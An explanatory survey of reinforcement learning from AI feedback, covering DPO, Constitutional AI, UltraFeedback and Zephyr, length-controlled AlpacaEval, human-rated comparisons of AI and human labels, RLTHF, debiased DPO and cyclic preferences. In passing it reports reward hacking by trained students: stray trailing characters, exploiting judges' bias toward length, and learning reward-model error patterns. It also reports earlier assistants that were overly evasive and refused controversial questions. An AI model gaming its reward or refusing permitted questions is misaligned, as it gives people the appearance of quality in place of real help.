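# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: using strong models as preference judges, what the labels cost, and Direct Nash Optimization

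## How a model's preferences become training data

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a family of methods that train a language model using AI judgements about which answers are better. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid workers read pairs of answers and mark the better one. RLAIF keeps almost all of that method but gets the labels from a model, called the judge. The judge may be far larger than the model being trained (the student), the same size, or the student itself.

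RLHF and RLAIF are both part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Before post-training, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and a convention on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops. Lambert divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers word by word; preference fine-tuning; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF and RLAIF are forms of preference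 fine-tuning and matter most where no program can check the result, as with tone, helpfulness or the handling of a dangerous request.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the move from RLHF to RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that an AI does. The questions are then how well the AI's probability matches the human one and how the mismatch affects the trained model.

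### From a comparison to an update

The usual pipeline runs as follows.

1. Developers take a model that has already gone through SFT and sample two or more answers from it for each of many prompts.
2. A judge, human or AI, compares the answers. Each verdict yields a preference pair: a prompt with one answer marked as better and one as worse.
3. The developers either fit a reward model to the pairs, which can then give any single answer a score, or they skip that model and train the student on the pairs directly.
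4. Training changes the student's weights so that answers of the preferred kind become more probable.
5. Throughout, a penalty holds the student close to where it started.

To get from verdicts to scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

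Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $r(x,y)$ is a hidden score for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them.

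The reward model is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Developers train it by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The student, which the formulas call the policy and write $\pi$, then trains towards this goal:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

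$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the answers the student writes to them. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before this training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the student's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the student shifts probability onto answers that the reference model would rarely give. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

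Without that penalty, the student tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, but the optimiser pushes the student toward any text that scores highly. Raising the score through these mistakes, without doing the task better, is called reward hacking. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used a penalty in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, but their students still often ended summaries with stray full stops or spaces, whether trained on human or AI labels. They suspected reward hacking and removed the extra characters before human raters saw the summaries.

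Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The goal above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

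where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

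The average is now over the preference pairs. Each fraction is the student's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, and the KL penalty is now implicit in $\beta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At the start of training the student equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose that after some updates, with $\beta=0.1$, the logarithm is +2 for the winning answer and −3 for the losing one. The bracket is then 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

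Each update in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is weighted more heavily for pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate. DPO is simple and takes little compute because it needs no sampling during training. However, it assumes that a single score per answer explains every preference. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) drops this assumption and uses general preferences, which need not form a consistent ranking.

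### Choices, rubrics and scores

AI feedback enters this pipeline in one of three forms. In the pairwise form, the judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. Lee and colleagues gave the judge instructions, the text, and the two candidates, followed by an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They then took the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. In some runs, they had the judge write out its reasoning and added it to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

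The order of the candidates can sway a judge (position bias), so each comparison is run twice, once in each order, and the results are averaged. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second, the averaged label is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. This soft label keeps the judge's uncertainty. A reward model trained on it minimises $-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability that A wins. This loss is lowest at $p=0.7$, which under Bradley-Terry means that A's reward is about 0.85 higher than B's. A hard label ("A won") would keep pushing that gap wider without limit. DPO as first published uses only a winner and a loser for each pair, so it treats a label of 0.7 the same as one of 0.99.

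A judge can also score several answers side by side against a rubric. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 four answers to the same prompt at once, because separate ratings can drift from one call to the next. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score meant, and gave a rationale for each rating. The researchers trained one reward model on these side-by-side scores and another on overall scores that GPT-4 had given to each answer alone, adding the same human-labelled datasets to both. On OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which neither model had seen in training, the first model agreed with people 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. On three other datasets, the two were within about a percentage point of each other. The two sets of scores differed both in whether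 GPT-4 rated aspects separately and in whether it saw the answers together, so the results don't show how much either difference mattered.

Rubric scores must be converted into pairs before DPO can use them. The usual method averages each answer's scores on the four aspects, takes the answer with the highest mean as the winner, and picks the loser at random from the other three. If the means are 4.5, 4.25, 3.0 and 2.0, the winner is the 4.5, and the loser may be the near-tie at 4.25 or the clear failure at 2.0. In either case, the pair doesn't record the size of the gap.

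The remaining form uses the judge's score directly as the reward while the student trains, with no reward model in between. Lee and colleagues call this direct RLAIF. The judge rates one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and the ten possible scores are averaged, weighted by the probability the judge gives each score token. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 yields 7.5. The result is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This method avoids a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model learns from answers the student wrote at the outset, and as the student changes, its answers look less and less like them. In the field's terms, the reward model's data stop being on-policy, meaning sampled from the current student. However, direct RLAIF calls the judge for every answer the student writes during training, while the pairwise method calls it only while the dataset is being built.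 Lee and colleagues therefore used their smallest judge, PaLM 2 XS, for these runs.

### Written principles in place of harm labels

The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harm. They also wanted the assistant to be less evasive. In their earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation. Written principles would also be easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels.

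Constitutional AI has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, a model trained with RLHF only for helpfulness answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. The researchers then prompted it to criticise its answer using a principle picked at random from a list of sixteen, and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. They repeated this four times per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

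In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate judge model, in most runs a pretrained model without any RLHF, compared them in a multiple-choice question based on one of sixteen principles. One principle begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and asks for the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The judge's probabilities for options A and B became soft labels, which worked much better than hard ones. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 0.4 and 0.6. A probability of 0.98, for example, became 0.6. Without the clamp, the student model learned to give more extreme responses.

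In its original form, AI feedback replaced human labels for harmlessness but relied on human work nearly everywhere else. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in an ad hoc way for research. They also report that when they trained the student too long, it became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though they judged this only by reading samples.

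### GPT-4's labels reach open models

Constitutional AI relied on Anthropic's own models, but in 2023 Cui and colleagues released a dataset of GPT-4's ratings that anyone could train on. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of seventeen. The pool ranged from small open models such as Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. It included models of different sizes from the same family so that a given writing style would not always go with good or bad answers. GPT-4 then rated all 255,864 answers.

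In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face trained a small chat model with no human annotation of their own. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then applied DPO to pairs made from the UltraFeedback ratings. Training runs typically took two to four hours on sixteen A100 processors. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions scored from 1 to 10, Zephyr reached 7.34, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. On the first version of AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored slightly lower than the Llama model, at 90.6% against 92.7%. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and had also produced the preference labels, so preferences peculiar to GPT-4 could have raised Zephyr's scores. The team considered only helpfulness, not safety.

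Zephyr's recipe contains two different kinds of distillation, the transfer of abilities from a strong model to a weaker one. Its SFT stage distils text. A teacher, here GPT-3.5 Turbo, writes answers, and training raises the student's probability of producing those very words:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $y$ is the teacher's answer. The student takes on everything in the text, mannerisms included. Before Tunstall and colleagues filtered the dialogues, their model would open with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences" even when the question was how to clean a car.

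Distilling preferences passes on much less information than training a student to imitate a model's answers, because the judge only marks which of two existing answers is better. Each mark carries at most one bit of information, whereas the answers in UltraFeedback average about 305 tokens. But preference data also shows the student bad answers labelled as bad, which imitation cannot do. The order of training matters too. In one experiment, the raw Mistral model failed to learn from the feedback when it was trained with DPO without SFT first.

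UltraFeedback's pool of answering models includes GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When one of their answers gets the top score, DPO trains the student towards a stronger model's text as well as towards the judge's preference, so either could explain a gain from such pairs. GPT-4 was also the judge, so it sometimes rated its own answers.

### AlpacaEval 2.0 and the length-controlled win rate

Much of the evidence on RLAIF comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions chosen to resemble what users typed into a public demonstration of the Alpaca model. The model under test answers each instruction, a judge compares that answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the average of the judge's preferences is the win rate. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The software shuffles the order of the two answers and uses the judge's token probabilities to give each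 comparison a graded preference. A model that the judge rated equal to the baseline would score 50%. The first version used a much weaker baseline, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is why Zephyr could score 90.6% on it. Scores from that version can't be compared with scores from version 2.0.

An AlpacaEval run costs under ten dollars and takes less than three minutes, according to the developers' documentation. The documentation also reports that, on about 650 instructions with four human verdicts each, the first version's GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, while a rule that always picks the longer answer agreed 62.2% of the time.

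Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easily a developer could exploit this. They took GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline itself, and changed only its prompt. Told to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons against its normal answers; told to give as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

$$q=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

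Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge picks answer $z_m$, from the tested model $m$, over answer $z_b$, from the baseline $b$. The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general strength. The middle term divides the difference in length between the answers by its standard deviation (std), then applies tanh so that very large differences add little more. $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms describe how that difficulty affects each model.

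The length-controlled (LC) win rate is calculated by fitting this formula, setting the length term to zero, and averaging the predictions over all the instructions. Suppose that on one instruction the strength and difficulty terms sum to −0.4 and the length term adds 0.8. The judge's predicted preference for the model is then $\sigma(0.4)$, or 60%. With length removed, it is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. The LC win rate is therefore a statistical estimate of what the judge would have preferred at equal length, made without rerunning the comparison on shortened answers.

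The length correction mostly works as intended, narrowing the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across concise and detailed prompts to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also changed the rankings on the March 2024 leaderboard. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model tuned with DPO that kept the best of sixteen attempts at each instruction, had led Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0%. After the correction, Claude 3 Opus led by 40.4% to 30.0%. Open models that had gone through preference training fell the furthest in the rankings, which fits the suspicion that they had been exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers.

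Rankings by LC win rate also match those of Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares anonymous models, more closely. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but with so few models the improvement is not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). A high correlation across models that range from weak to the strongest is also weak evidence that a two-point lead between similar models is real.

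The length correction addresses only the judge's bias toward longer answers. *AlpacaEval* cautions that a judge may also favour models fine-tuned on outputs from the model behind it, as many students in RLAIF experiments are. Dubois and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, used as judges, ranked five commercial models in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo did, although Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5%, compared with 32.7% from GPT-4 Turbo. The comparison did not include a student trained on a judge's own labels.

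## Studies in which people rated the results

A benchmark's AI judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the AI judge that labeled the training data. Using human raters avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues at Google ran the first human-rated comparison of AI and human labels, released in 2023 and published in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Constitutional AI had earlier combined human and AI labels without comparing them. Lee and colleagues trained separate models on each kind of label and asked people which answers they preferred.

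### The PaLM 2 comparison

The experiments covered summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogue, and giving harmless ones. For each task, Lee and colleagues took a public dataset in which people had compared pairs of answers. OpenAI had collected about 92,000 pairs of summaries, and Anthropic more than 40,000 pairs for each dialogue task. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, relabel the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a separate copy of a smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. Since both sides used the same prompts and candidate answers, any difference between the two trained copies should come mostly from the labels.

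The human evaluation covered about 2,000 items, each a prompt with answers from several models. Three people independently ranked the answers to each item, without ties. Their agreement was between 0.6 and 0.7, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named model won.

| Comparison | Task | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
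| RLAIF over SFT | Summaries | 71% | 59% |
| RLHF over SFT | Summaries | 73% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | Summaries | 50% | 47% |
| RLAIF over SFT | Helpfulness | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over SFT | Helpfulness | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | Helpfulness | 52% | 50% |

On both tasks, the students trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels tied, within the precision of the test. Both kinds of training had made the summaries longer, from 132 characters on average to 161 with human labels and 164 with AI labels. Lee and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression, much as the LC win rate does, but fitted it to the choices of human raters. The adjustment removed about half of the students' lead over the SFT model, but the two groups of students remained tied. The researchers call the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has captured how length sways people.

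Training on AI labels produced harmless answers more often than training on human labels. Raters marked each answer as harmful or harmless instead of ranking them, because many answers were equally safe. They judged 64% of the SFT model's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF student's and 88% of the RLAIF student's. Adjusting for length slightly widened the gap between the two students, to 78% against 91%. This measure doesn't account for helpfulness, so an assistant that declined every request would score 100%.

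### How good the judge has to be

Lee and colleagues also checked how often judges of different sizes agreed with the human labels on summaries, using only summaries where the human annotator had been very confident, which are presumably the easier ones. PaLM 2 L agreed 78.0% of the time, the smaller PaLM 2 S 73.8%, and PaLM 2 XS 62.7%. OpenAI had estimated that its own annotators agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, so the largest judge looks about as reliable as a person, though the easier summaries may have raised its score. On the dialogue tasks, the best prompts reached 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

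Even a weak judge gave useful labels. When PaLM 2 XS labelled the summaries for a student of its own size, people preferred the student to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% with the large judge. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after the length adjustment both figures were 59%. One likely reason is that a reward model averages over tens of thousands of labels, so random errors partly cancel. The reward model trained on the small judge's labels matched held-out human choices 66.4% of the time. The judge itself matched human choices less often, on a different test that was probably easier.

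Direct RLAIF, which uses the judge's 1-to-10 score as the reward, did better still with the same small judge. Its summaries beat the SFT model's 74% of the time (65% adjusted) and the same-size student's 60% of the time (56% adjusted). Lee and colleagues suggest that using the judge's scores directly helped because the reward model had captured its preferences imperfectly and became less accurate as the student changed during training. On helpfulness, direct RLAIF won 66% of comparisons with the SFT model. The judge in that test was the same checkpoint as the student before reinforcement learning, which makes it an early case of a model improving by training on its own judgements.

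Another experiment seems to contradict the result with the small judge. Lee and colleagues trained two students on labels from PaLM 2 L, changing only the prompt given to the judge. The better prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the student trained with it 59% of the time. This gain of two points made a visible difference, even though losing fifteen points by using the small judge had made hardly any. Lee and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from only two students. The results also seem to vary between rating sessions, since a student trained with the better prompt beat the SFT model 71% of the time in the main comparison and 67% in this one.

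### Less accurate reward models, equally good students

The appendix contains a puzzle. Reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting held-out human choices on every task:

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Yet the students tied on two tasks, and on the third the student with the less accurate reward model won.

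The test may partly explain this. The held-out labels came from the same pools of annotators as the human training labels, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning those annotators' particular habits. The people who rated the trained student models had no reason to share those habits.

Liu and colleagues' statistical survey gives a more general reason, reward hacking. Held-out accuracy reflects a reward model's errors across the answers in the dataset, but the student's quality depends on the reward model's errors on the high-scoring answers that training pushes the student toward.

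A less accurate reward model may well train the better student if its errors have no pattern. Suppose one reward model ranks 20% of pairs wrongly, always because it overrates summaries that end in a question. Its student will learn to end every summary with a question. If another reward model ranks 26% of pairs wrongly but with no pattern, its student has no consistent error to exploit. Nobody has shown that this happened with PaLM 2, but the experiment with two prompts fits the idea. The reward model trained on labels from the simpler prompt was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%, but its student lost to the other student.

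The human evaluation may also have been too imprecise to detect a small difference, since a comparison on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about four points in either direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that the best way to test a reward model is to train a student with it and have people rate the student's responses.

### How far the result reaches

The study shows that a large model's labels could replace an existing set of human labels for training a small model on short tasks. The researchers estimate that the large model's labels cost less than a tenth as much. Raters could check a summary against a Reddit post without any special knowledge. With long reports, computer code or medical advice, however, a rater may prefer an answer without being able to tell that it is wrong.

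The human labels were also weaker than they could have been. They dated from 2020 and 2022, and annotators had given them to other models' answers. A developer with enough money could buy new labels on the student's own answers. AI preferences also influenced the RLHF student somewhat, because Lee and colleagues used an AI judge and a manual check of a dozen answers to choose which checkpoint of each student people would rate. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful gain after the adjustment for length.

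Models with equal win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed when reading the summaries that the RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, when the RLAIF model did not. The RLAIF model sometimes wrote run-on sentences. When people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences between the two models were not statistically significant.

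### Later ratings and expert fields

Human ratings are scarce in the later work. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small blind test that compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, with rewards from a pipeline built on prompted language models. By majority verdict of four AI judges, the trained model won 63.3% of comparisons and lost 13.3%. By majority verdict of human annotators, it won 50.7% and lost 8.7%. The annotators found no clear winner much more often than the AI judges did, but among comparisons with a winner, the trained model's share was similar (85% for the annotators and 83% for the AI judges). The annotators were not experts. The result supports AI rewards but does not compare them with human ones, because no model in the test had learned from human labels.

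Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of specially trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) casts doubt on how reliable that standard is. Mental health experts rated AI answers, and their intraclass correlation on one factor, boundaries, was 0.087. This statistic estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, so over 90% came from the raters or from chance. If the figure describes single ratings, averaging three experts' ratings would raise it only to about 0.22. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label could do the most damage.

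The experts seem to have applied different professional frameworks, and the paper warns that averaging their ratings produces labels that match nobody's judgement. An AI judge might well be more consistent on such questions because it would apply the same framework every time, but developers would still have to decide whether that framework was the right one. The study compares experts with one another and doesn't test models trained on expert or AI labels.

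### Sending only some pairs to people

Lee and colleagues tried the simplest way of combining AI and human labels on summaries, training one reward model on both sets. Combining them could help if AI labels are cheap and human labels catch different mistakes. The resulting student beat the SFT model 71% of the time, against 74% for a student trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. They suggested that a different arrangement might work, such as using much more AI feedback than human feedback, or using AI feedback first and human feedback afterwards.

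Later researchers have tried to choose which pairs people should label. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to find the labels most likely to be wrong.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The method sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong agreement suggests an easy pair with a correct label. If the reward model contradicts a label it has just trained on, that label is suspect.
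3. The method reverses the most strongly contradicted labels automatically and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people.
4. A new reward model trains on the human-checked pairs, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look safe. The cycle then repeats.

The final reward model relabels the whole dataset, and a three-billion-parameter student trains on the relabeled data with DPO. The table shows how often each student beat the SFT model. The students in the last two rows trained only on human labels, either as originally collected or after cleaning.

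| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On dialogue, GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement over the SFT model, one of the clearer cases of AI labels falling short. Human labels helped much more when the pairs were chosen than when the same number of labels was spread at random. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, human labels barely improved the reward model unless the method also repeated them and left out doubtful AI labels. This may help explain why simply pooling human and AI labels did not help Lee and colleagues.

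The claim that 6–7% of the human labeling beats all of it needs more caution. To clean the human data, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of them on dialogue and 20% on summaries. They treated the cleaned labels as the truth throughout, and used them whenever their method called for a person to judge a doubtful pair. The few human labels the method used therefore carried information from the whole human dataset, and a developer without such a dataset could not get labels like these. GPT-4o was only 1.8 points behind the original human labels on dialogue and 0.2 points behind on summaries, close to the tie that Lee and colleagues found.

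No people rated these student models either. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge because a GPT model might have favoured students trained on GPT labels.

Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, also studied which pairs to send to people. According to Lambert's lecture slides, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, this line of work found that on broader evaluations that include reasoning, the best mixture sends hard examples to people and most of the rest to AI. Lambert adds that no study has mapped the right balance across all domains, partly because academic groups struggle to obtain good human data.

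### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, take a different route. They use the human labels to measure the judge's error and then subtract it from the training loss. The method, debiased DPO (DDPO), needs a small set of pairs with both a human and an AI label:

$$\hat L_{\mathrm{DDPO}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\text{AI})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\big[\ell_j(\text{AI})-\ell_j(\text{human})\big]$$

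$\ell$ is the DPO loss on one pair, computed with the label in brackets. The first sum runs over the $N$ pairs that have only AI labels, and the second over the $n$ pairs that have both. The weight $w_j$ corrects for differences in how the two sets of answers were generated, and equals 1 if the same model generated both sets.

Suppose a student's average loss is 0.50 on the large AI-labelled set. On the small set, with weights of 1, its loss is 0.48 under the AI labels and 0.60 under the human labels. The AI labels understate its loss by 0.12, and adding this to 0.50 gives a corrected loss of 0.62. Training on the corrected loss favours students that do well by human standards, even though the judge still supplies most of the labels.

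The researchers prove an upper limit on how far the trained student can fall short of the best one. The part of that limit due to scarce human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. With human labels alone, it would be proportional to $\sqrt{1/n}$. If the judge disagrees with people 22% of the time, as PaLM 2 L did, 1,000 human labels would reduce this term as much as roughly 4,500 would without the judge. The proof assumes that the weights are bounded, which requires the human-labelled pairs to cover the kinds of answers in the AI-labelled set, so a few hundred labels on easy questions would do little to correct a judge's mistakes on hard ones.

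Xia and colleagues also propose a version that estimates how often people would prefer the student to its reference model, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. One of its error terms is the judge's error multiplied by the error in modelling where the human-labelled answers came from, so the term is small if either error is small.

The first experiments are encouraging but artificial. To imitate a flawed judge, the researchers reversed 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs. On a task of writing positive film reviews, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels beat the SFT model 83.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for DDPO and 96.1% for DPO on entirely correct labels. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews, and GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels for this task.

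Random reversals are an easier problem than a real judge's bias. If 80% of people prefer answer A, reversing 40% of their labels at random still leaves A with 56% of the votes on average. A judge biased toward long answers reverses the winner every time on a particular kind of pair. The theory covers this case, but the experiment mainly tests the removal of random noise.

### Noisy people and biased judges

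As a rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources, Lambert's textbook describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as the reverse. Noise means errors that vary from label to label and cancel out over many labels, while bias means errors that point the same way each time.

If 60% of people would choose answer A in a pair and an AI judge always estimates 70%, the judge is off by ten points. One person's vote is a very poor estimate of the 60%, and it would take about 24 votes for the typical error to fall to ten points. For one pair, the judge is therefore better value. But if it makes the same error on every pair where A is the longer answer, more AI labels will only strengthen the student model's preference for longer answers, while the human errors would average out over thousands of such pairs.

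The evidence supports the first half of the rule fairly well. OpenAI's annotators disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, and the cleaning step in *RLTHF* improved the students on both tasks. Dataset builders also plan for noisy labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, has three to five people label each pair and keeps the three labels that agree most. This makes the labels more consistent, but it could also discard the label of the only annotator who spotted an error.

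The claim that human data has low bias is harder to accept. Lambert's own chapter on preference data says that people tend to judge an answer by its opening, like flattery, and prefer length and certain formatting, among other biases. In the PaLM 2 experiments, training on human labels lengthened the summaries almost exactly as much as training on AI labels did. Some of the extra text was probably useful, but these results give no sign that people were less drawn to length than the AI judge.

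AI labels can also be noisy. Swapping the order of the two answers often changed the small PaLM 2 judge's verdict. The harmlessness result also fits the rule badly, because people found the model trained on the supposedly more biased labels safer.

Measuring bias also requires a target, and the disagreement among mental health experts shows how hard it can be to choose one. If two clinicians disagree about what makes a good answer to a suicidal person, collecting more labels will not average out the difference. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target as an open statistical question. A reward model could be trained to match the preferences of the average person, of a particular group or of each individual, and the same judge's bias would differ depending on which target was used.

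## The theory behind Direct Nash Optimization

Some preferences are cyclic, or intransitive, and no set of scores can fit them. Suppose a judge compares three answers to one prompt and prefers A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. To fit the first two results, A must score higher than B, and B higher than C. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A usually beats C, but A loses to C 60% of the time.

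A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A single judge can also have cyclic preferences if it attends to different qualities in different comparisons.

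Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can match the majority's choice on every pair exactly when no such cycle exists. They also show that if people rank answers partly at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. This is less of a problem for reward models than it sounds, because a single cycle anywhere counts, even one among three poor answers that a trained student would never give.

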